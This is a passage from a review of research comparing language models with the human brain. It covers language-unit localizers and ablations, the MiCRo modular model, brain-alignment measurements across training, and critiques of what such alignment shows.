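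This result undermines the earlier signs of reasoning and social units. It does not affect the language result, because Jamaa and colleagues did not test the contrast between sentences and non-words. The social localizer also has only ten stories per condition, which is very few for identifying hundreds or thousands of units.

### Is the language result sound?

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) criticises the sentence/non-word test. LLMs contain a few outlier units whose activity can be 20 times that of others in the same layer. Models depend on these units so heavily that rounding their values can ruin the output. If the localizer happened to select them, setting them to zero would wreck a model's language even if they had no special role in language.

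Comparison with random units does little to rule this out. If 20 of a model's 131,072 units were outliers, only about 1 in 40 random draws of 164 units would include one. A few outliers could also explain why Gemma-2B collapsed after losing 46 units, though nobody has shown that they do.

The objection is weakened by the fact that *t* does not depend on a unit's scale. Multiplying a unit's activity by 20 also multiplies its variation by 20, so *t* stays the same. An outlier would therefore be selected only if it responded reliably more to sentences. The objection also does not apply to the response patterns or brain predictions, since neither involves switching units off. Setting the language units to their average activity instead of zero would be a good way to settle the matter, because it disturbs a model less.

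In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) ran that check for a different contrast. They adapted the localizer to compare grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. When they split the sentences for a phenomenon in half and ran the localizer on each half, 63% to 95% of the selected units were the same. When they instead divided grammatical sentences into two arbitrary groups, the overlap was about 1%, so the method was not just picking the same outliers each time.

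Setting the grammar units to zero reduced accuracy by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 for random units. Setting them to their average activity instead also reduced accuracy more than random ablation did. But the average drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Gemma, so the causal evidence is strong for some models and nearly absent for others. Different kinds of agreement, such as "the keys are" and "these keys", shared many units, but no unit was among the top 1% for all 67 phenomena.

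Hanna and colleagues also tested whether formal and functional competence use separate machinery. They looked for circuits, small sets of connections that let a model do a task even when the rest of the model receives misleading activity. They found circuits for five formal tasks, such as subject-verb agreement, and five functional ones, such as naming capital cities, in five models of two to eight billion parameters. To measure the overlap between two circuits, they divided the number of connections in both by the number in at least one of them.

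The median overlap between circuits was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks and 0.11 for pairs of one formal and one functional task. If the models had a single network for language, the difference should have been much larger. The researchers did find some separation when they ran one task's circuit on another task. On a scale where 1 is the whole model's performance, formal circuits scored a median of 0.11 on other formal tasks, compared with medians of 0.01 and 0.05 when circuits were swapped between formal and functional tasks.

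The choice of method can even reverse a result. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English in 17 models. They first ranked neurons by how much a small change in each would affect the model's predictions. Removing the top Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but removing the top English neurons clearly hurt English more than Chinese in only five. They then ranked neurons in nine of the models by how much more active they were for one language, which is closer to AlKhamissi's approach. With this ranking, Chinese and English each gave a clear result in seven of the nine.

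The audit by Wu and colleagues shows that a unit can be very active without mattering much, and that one ranking method is not enough to map a model's functions. It compared two languages, so it does not test whether models separate language from non-language. None of these later studies repeated the ablation of sentence-selective units, so the finding that a few such units can be vital to a model still stands, but it is uncertain whether they form a language network in the human sense.

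### MiCRo: building the specialisation in

Instead of searching for specialised parts, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, built a model that has them by design. They presented MiCRo at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They started from five small existing models, the largest with three billion parameters, and made four copies of every layer. Each copy is a module, or "expert", named after a function of the brain:

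- **Language**, after the human language network.
- **Logic**, after the Multiple Demand network.
- **Social**, after the Theory of Mind network.
- **World**, after the default mode network, which is active when people rest, remember or imagine, and which links information over long stretches of a story.

In each layer, a small network called a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to one module. MiCRo therefore uses about as much computation per token as the original model, even though it has many more parameters.

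The training data for the first two stages came partly from other AI models. The team drew about 1,000 problems for each of the logic, social and world modules from 19 existing datasets. OpenAI's o1 wrote step-by-step answers, and GPT-4o assigned each sentence of the answers to one of the four modules. This gave 3,055 examples. Training then had three stages:

1. The team trained only the modules on these examples. GPT-4o's labels determined which module handled each token.
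2. They froze the modules and trained only the routers on the same examples, now without using the labels to direct tokens. During this stage, each token went to a blend of the two modules the router favoured most.
3. They trained the whole model on Tülu-3, a general collection of 939,000 instructions and answers. This is about 300 times as many examples as in the first two stages, and none of them had module labels.

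All three stages used the ordinary goal of predicting the next token.

An EPFL article illustrates the result with a dinner bill. Emma wants to split 60 Swiss francs among three friends, but she knows that Jake has lost his job and is too proud to admit he is struggling. In MiCRo's early layers, the language module tends to handle most of the text. In later layers, the router sends the numbers to the logic module, which divides the bill into 20 francs each. It sends words about Jake's job and pride to the social module, which can detect the hint that Emma might quietly pay Jake's share. Tokens can draw on earlier tokens that went through other modules, so an answer can combine the sum with Jake's situation.

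### How well does MiCRo work?

AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the routing with human ratings of 1,000 six-word sentences. The more a sentence concerned someone's mental state, the more the router used the social module (a correlation of 0.7). The raters had no connection with MiCRo, so this is better evidence than agreement with GPT-4o's labels would be.

Removing modules had mostly the expected effects. The versions built on Llama models did much worse on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, without the logic module and slightly better without the social module. Removing the language module hurt performance on every benchmark. On broader tests, some groups of questions depended on one module and others on several.

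Users can also steer the model by switching modules off. Answers became more social with only the social module active, and more analytical with only the logic module. AlKhamissi told EPFL that this works "by intervening in the architecture itself without doing any prompting". The evidence is a set of example answers, so it is hard to judge how reliably steering works or how it compares with a well-written prompt.

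To test whether the brain-like division improves performance, the team trained two baselines on the same total amount of data. One had four copies of each layer and a router, but no staged training to make the copies specialise. The other was an ordinary model without modules. On four reasoning benchmarks, MiCRo matched or beat the baseline with unspecialised modules. The one-billion-parameter Llama version gained significantly from specialisation, but the three-billion version differed significantly from its baselines only on some benchmarks.

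The team reported further gains from switching off the least useful module. For two of the benchmarks, they reported the best score with either one module or none removed, so the result could not be lower than the full model's. To get these gains, a user would have to know in advance which module to remove.

They also tested similarity to human behaviour with CogBench, which draws ten measures from seven psychology experiments, covering traits such as risk-taking. Each measure is scaled so that random behaviour scores 0 and average human behaviour scores 1. For a score *s*, the team defined the error as

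|*s* − 1| / max(1, *s*)

and subtracted the average error from 1. A model that scores 0.5 on a measure has an error of 0.5, and so does one that scores 2, because overshooting human behaviour also counts against it. The one-billion-parameter Llama version of MiCRo came out closer to people than both baselines, while the team described the results across all the models as competitive.

### Did the model find its experts "on its own"?

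The team also ran the three brain localizers on the finished MiCRo models. Hard arithmetic mainly activated units in the logic module. Sentences mainly activated units in the language module in early layers, but in the world module in later ones. The social localizer worked less well, though it improved with model size. On an earlier project page, AlKhamissi and colleagues had reported that it did not identify the social module.

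AlKhamissi told EPFL that the team had simply applied the neuroscientists' procedure to the model, and that "the model was able to identify those experts on its own". The localizer had no access to the module labels, but the team had already trained the logic module on sentences that GPT-4o had labelled as logic. Hard sums activate this module, which confirms that the training worked but doesn't show that models naturally organise themselves like brains.

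Some of the results go beyond what the team imposed. Nothing in the training required the language module to dominate the early layers, and the specialisation largely survived the third stage, when training could have undone it. This suggests that the division is at least compatible with good performance in small models. It is still unknown whether the modules resemble the brain networks they are named after, because suitable recordings from networks other than the language network are scarce.

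To find out whether language models in general have specialised parts, researchers have to study models that nobody divided in advance. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six such models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Each task used pairs of problems that differed in one detail, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron in the models' feed-forward layers, they multiplied the difference in its activity between the two problems by how sensitive the answer was to that neuron. The result estimates how much the neuron contributes to getting the answer right.

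Each task's most important 0.1% of neurons overlapped by 12.9% with those of tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% with those of tasks in other domains. Disabling one task's neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 points on other tasks in its domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. Disabling the social neurons had the weakest effect, lowering accuracy by 7.9 points within their domain and 2.0 outside it. In GPT-2, which cannot solve the reasoning tasks, the language neurons were distinct from the rest, but the neurons for the three kinds of reasoning were not distinct from one another.

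Disabling language neurons lowered scores in the other domains by less than half a point on average, much as people with aphasia can still reason. AlKhamissi and colleagues had found no such separation when they removed language units. The two methods probably select different kinds of units. Han and colleagues' method picks neurons that determine a particular choice, such as between "is" and "are", while the sentence/non-word localizer picks units that respond to connected language in general. Without those units, a model can't understand the question.

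AlKhamissi told EPFL that current language models do not show as clear a division of labour as the brain does. Han and colleagues' results suggest that larger models are more specialised than the localizers had revealed. The researchers also argue that specialisation can arise without the brain's need to save energy, since training does not penalise an LLM for using more neurons. They suggest that it arises because separate neurons keep different kinds of computation from interfering with one another. But they assigned many tasks to brain networks without testing those tasks in people. LLMs also learn from human-written text, so they are not a fully independent second case of intelligence organising itself this way.

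## How closely do language models match the brain, and what does a match show?

AlKhamissi's work suggests that larger LLMs do not resemble the human language network more closely, even if they are more specialised. A model's match to that network stops improving early in training, long before the model stops learning.

In *Instruction-tuning aligns LLMs to the human brain* (2023), AlKhamissi, Khai Loong Aw and three others reported that training models to follow instructions improved their match to the brain's language network, and that the match also rose with model size and world knowledge. Results since then have been mixed. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026), Sourati, Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gao and colleagues in which two instruction-tuned models predicted readers' brain activity no better than the original models.

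*Brain-like language processing via a shallow untrained multihead attention network* (2024) instead used a small, untrained network. The third paper introduced TopoLM, a model whose units have positions in space. In the brain, neurons with similar functions tend to sit close together, and some clusters seem to specialise in verbs or nouns. The TopoLM team added a training rule that encourages neighbouring units to behave alike. According to EPFL's *A new AI language model that mimics the organization of the brain* (2025), the model developed some clusters that match activity in human brains and others that nobody has yet looked for in people.

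### Following the match through training

In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They tested eight sizes, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, each at 34 points from the untrained network to the finished model, which had trained on about 300 billion tokens. For every copy, they picked 128 language units with the localizer and used regression to predict recordings from five brain datasets.

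Such recordings can be easy to predict for the wrong reasons. The fMRI signal changes slowly, and neighbouring sentences in a passage share a topic. If researchers divide sentences at random between fitting and testing, a feature that encodes only how close together the sentences were can predict the recordings better than an LLM. AlKhamissi and colleagues therefore tested the models on topics or stretches of story left out of the fitting. On one dataset, this halved the raw scores of trained models and reduced those of untrained models even more.

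They also gave the models random strings of tokens in place of the sentences people had read. A sound measure should give a much lower score for random strings, and regression did. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares overall patterns of similarity without fitting weights, gave them about the same score as real sentences. It even scored untrained models higher than trained ones.

For roughly the first 128 million tokens, the models matched the brain no better than they had before training. Alignment then rose steeply, peaked between 2 and 8 billion tokens, and levelled off or declined. The steep rise happened within the first 5.6% of training, and the curve looked much the same at every model size. The match to V1, an early visual area that served as a control, hardly changed.

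Eight billion tokens is still far more language than a child hears. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites evidence that GPT-2 can predict brain responses after training on 100 million words, about a decade of a child's input. The Pythia models had barely started to improve after a similar amount of text. The GPT-2 evidence comes from a single brain dataset, so it is unclear how much the two results conflict.

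### Grammar, size and reading times

The team compared the rise in alignment with scores on two tests of formal competence, BLiMP and SyntaxGym, and six tests of functional competence. The functional tests included questions about science, social situations and everyday physics. Formal scores levelled off at around 4 billion tokens, while functional scores kept rising.

The team then used each kind of score to predict alignment across the checkpoints. Formal scores did better in every comparison (*p* < 0.002). That *p*-value probably overstates the certainty, because successive checkpoints of one model are not independent.

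AlKhamissi and colleagues wrote that formal competence "actively drives brain alignment" early in training. Their data don't show this. Any two curves that rise early and then flatten will correlate, whatever the cause, and alignment rose before the formal scores did. The team suggests that the scores lagged because tests marked right or wrong hide gradual progress. An earlier paper by Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2023) also complicates the emphasis on grammar. According to its title, word meaning, not syntactic structure, is the main contributor to models' similarity to the language network.

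Larger models did not match the brain better. Average alignment fell as models grew from one billion to 6.9 billion parameters. Earlier studies had often used every unit in a layer, which gives the regression more predictors when the model is larger. Using 128 units from each model removes that advantage. It could also disadvantage large models by using a smaller fraction of their units, but the ranking stayed largely the same with 1,024 and 4,096 units.

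The team also measured behavioural alignment, using the reading times of 180 people who read stories word by word. People slow down at words they find hard. If a model predicts those words poorly, its prediction errors will correlate with the reading times.

During about the first 2 billion tokens of training, copies that were better at predicting text or matching reading times also matched the brain better. Both correlations then weakened, and in the larger models the correlation between matching the brain and matching reading times became negative late in training.

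AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute the change in correlation to the models becoming better than people at guessing the next word. A model trained on thousands of mentions of an obscure name can predict it where a human reader would stumble. But the correlation weakened partly because alignment, once it has levelled off, varies too little for anything to correlate with it strongly. This simpler explanation doesn't account for the negative correlations.

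The word "outgrow" in the paper's subtitle means that models keep gaining knowledge and reasoning ability after their match to the language network stops improving. In people, those abilities depend largely on other brain networks, so there is no obvious reason to expect a model that reasons better to match the language network more closely.

As a check, the team tested SmolLM2-360M, a model from another family, between 250 billion and 4 trillion training tokens. Its average alignment stayed between 0.47 and 0.54. This fits an early plateau, but it's a weak test of the contrast with functional competence, because the model's average functional score rose only from 0.52 to 0.57.

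### How good is the match?

The team concluded that models still have room to improve on these benchmarks. That is true on average, but the datasets differ widely. The table gives each dataset's estimated ceiling and SmolLM2's score, as a share of that ceiling, after training on 4 trillion tokens.

| What people read or heard | Ceiling (correlation) | SmolLM2's share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
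| Short passages, read (two fMRI experiments) | 0.09 and 0.14 | 1.05 |
| Eight-word sentences, read (electrodes on the brain) | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Six-word sentences, read (fMRI) | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Eight stories, heard (fMRI) | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Two stories, heard (fMRI) | 0.18 | 0.05 |

On the short passages the model gets a "perfect" score, which means only that it predicts a person's activity about as well as other people's recordings do. This ceiling is very low, with a raw correlation of about 0.1, which accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in the recordings.

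The model predicts almost nothing on the stories. Models may not capture well how the brain follows a long narrative, or the data may be inadequate. Each story dataset has only five participants, and for one of them the team had to estimate the position of the language network from an atlas.

### Why does an untrained network score well?

Even on topics left out of the fitting, untrained models scored about half as high as trained ones. To find out why, AlKhamissi and colleagues built small networks with random weights. Networks that combined information from the whole sentence, even by simply averaging its tokens, matched the brain better than those that used only the last token. Within a single transformer layer, the best match came from combining attention, which mixes information between words, with a signal for each word's position.

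A network with random weights still preserves some information about a sentence, so sentences with similar words or similar lengths tend to produce similar activity. Fitting the regression to the brain data then identifies which of this information is useful, and so in effect supplies some of the training that the network lacks.

The team concluded that the design of a transformer makes it partly resemble the language network even before training. The untrained models also did better than chance on the grammar tests, though not on the functional ones, which supports this view. But if an untrained network gets half the score, only the other half can reflect what a model has learned about language, so researchers should report the untrained score alongside the trained one.

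### Beyond the language network

If models outgrow the language network, they might come to resemble other parts of the brain. AlKhamissi and colleagues expected models with greater functional competence to match the Multiple Demand network more closely, but they could not test this because the texts in existing datasets do not reliably engage that network.

*Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026), which AlKhamissi co-authored, used fMRI recordings of 170 people who thought of original uses for everyday objects. One participant suggested using a kite as writing paper. In a control task, people named an ordinary property of the object, such as "rectangular".

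Each person saw only about 23 objects per task, too few for regression, so the team used representational similarity analysis (RSA). For every pair of objects, RSA measures how much the brain's responses differ and how much the model's internal activity differs, then checks whether the two sets of differences rank the pairs in the same order.

Before the models began to answer, larger models matched the default mode network better (*r* = 0.55), and so did models with more original ideas (*r* = 0.52). Neither link was significant for the control task, or for a network that deals with touch and movement. These links are suggestive but depend on choices in the analysis. The link with size appeared when the team used activity at the last token, and the link with originality appeared when they averaged over all tokens. In most of their analyses, the overall match was about as good for the control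 task as for the creative one. *From Language to Cognition* had judged RSA unsuitable for current language datasets, partly because it separated real sentences from random strings less clearly than regression did.

The team also compared versions of one Llama model as they wrote their answers. A version trained for creativity matched the brain activity behind people's more creative ideas, but not the activity behind their less creative ones. A version trained on step-by-step reasoning had a negative match to the activity behind creative ideas. The team suggests that reasoning training may reduce creativity, though a few small models are limited evidence for this.

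Sourati and colleagues looked at more regions. They used prompts or extra training to turn each of three models into six "experts", on subjects such as numbers, space and social life. For each subject, they ranked the experts by how well they predicted activity in the brain region linked to it. In all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, the matching expert ranked better than chance on average, and 12 of the results were statistically significant.

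The effect is small. The matching expert's average rank was 2.95 out of 6, where chance is 3.5. When the researchers shuffled the experts' labels and chose the best settings in the same way, the average was 3.19, so choosing favourable settings accounts for more than half of the improvement over chance. The rest is significant, and the models' overall accuracy barely changed. An average over the brain, or over one network, can therefore miss changes in what a model represents.

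In Foom's *Language models resemble more than just language cortex*, AlKhamissi said that models' similarity to the brain is probably still improving, but added, "We're not 100% sure about it."

### Does predicting the brain mean working like it?

The main objection to this line of research is that a model can predict brain activity without working as the brain does. A good prediction shows that the model's activity contains information related to the brain's response, but not how either system produced that information.

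The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* reports that language models trained only on text can predict activity in the auditory cortex while people listen to speech. When researchers disrupted one model's information about word length, it could no longer predict this activity. The model had been relying on the fact that longer words generally take longer to say.

A similar problem affects the idea that the brain, like an LLM, constantly predicts the next word. Some brain activity seems to reflect a word before the person hears it. An eLife commentary, *Language Models*, describes how Schönmann and colleagues (2026) explained this without assuming that the brain predicts anything. Neighbouring words carry information about one another, as in "Statue of Liberty", so activity caused by the earlier words is already related to the next one.

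*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) states that nobody yet has a criterion for telling a shared mechanism from a superficial correlation. One reason is that scientists do not know enough about the steps the brain takes to process language to compare them with a model's.

*Are Language Models Models?* (Resnik, 2026) goes further and rejects the description of LLMs as cognitive models. Resnik uses three levels of explanation from the neuroscientist David Marr: the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry it out. He finds that description clearly false for the physical parts, poorly motivated for the procedure, and problematic for the problem being solved. He still considers LLMs good candidates for research tools.

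Defenders of the comparison often claim less than their critics suppose. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) argues only that models and the brain's language network have something in common, and denies that they correspond one to one. Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) go further in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*. They see a close parallel between how an LLM represents many kinds of linguistic structure together, as patterns across many units, and how populations of neurons encode information.

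Defenders have also answered some of the technical criticisms. In *Open reviews* (2025), Samuel Nastase lists many studies that had already kept neighbouring stretches of data together instead of shuffling them, though he admits that his selection is biased. Parra (2026) found in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* that the correlations remain when researchers reduce the number of dimensions, so they are not just a result of having many units to choose from. These replies show that the correlations are real, but they leave the question of mechanism open.

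Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) used LLMs to choose sentences that drove or suppressed activity in the human language network. This is a harder test than fitting old recordings, because a model that relies on an accidental correlation is likely to fail on sentences chosen to produce extreme responses. But a model could predict how strongly the network responds without processing sentences the same way.

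AlKhamissi told EPFL that his PhD work concerns a "virtuous circle between neuroscience and AI", in which findings about the brain improve models and the models then help to explain the brain. This case for the research doesn't depend on models and brains sharing a mechanism. But to help explain the brain, a model needs to make predictions that experiments could prove wrong. TopoLM predicts clusters that haven't yet been observed in the brain, and Schrimpf told EPFL that the team would work with colleagues in the United States to look for them in people.

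### The Re-Align workshop

Researchers discussed these disputes at Re-Align (2025), the second Workshop on Representational Alignment, held in Singapore on 28 April as part of the ICLR conference. The central question was when and why intelligent systems learn aligned representations, and how people can intervene on that alignment. Another question was how far alignment indicates shared computational strategies. The organisers noted that researchers agreed little on which measure best identifies similarity.

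The programme included a hackathon. Cheung, Dong and colleagues continued it at a neuroscience conference that August, in *Representational Alignment (Re^3-Align Collaborative Hackathon)* (2025). Blue Teams looked for very different models with similar representations, while Red Teams looked for differences between models that ought to be alike.

AlKhamissi is not among the six organisers named on the workshop's site for 2025. The following year, ICLR listed AlKhamissi, Grant and Dong (2026) for the workshop's opening remarks, under the heading "organizer remarks". ICLR's *Representational Alignment (Re⁴-Align)* (2026) counted 688 papers on the subject among that year's submissions to the conference, up from 303 two years earlier.

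In 2026 the hackathon became a competition with a leaderboard. Re-Align singled out a Red Team entry that made models look different by restricting the range of meanings in the inputs. This worked because broad differences between categories of input account for most of a CKA score. In earlier tests by AlKhamissi and colleagues, CKA failed to distinguish sentences from random strings.
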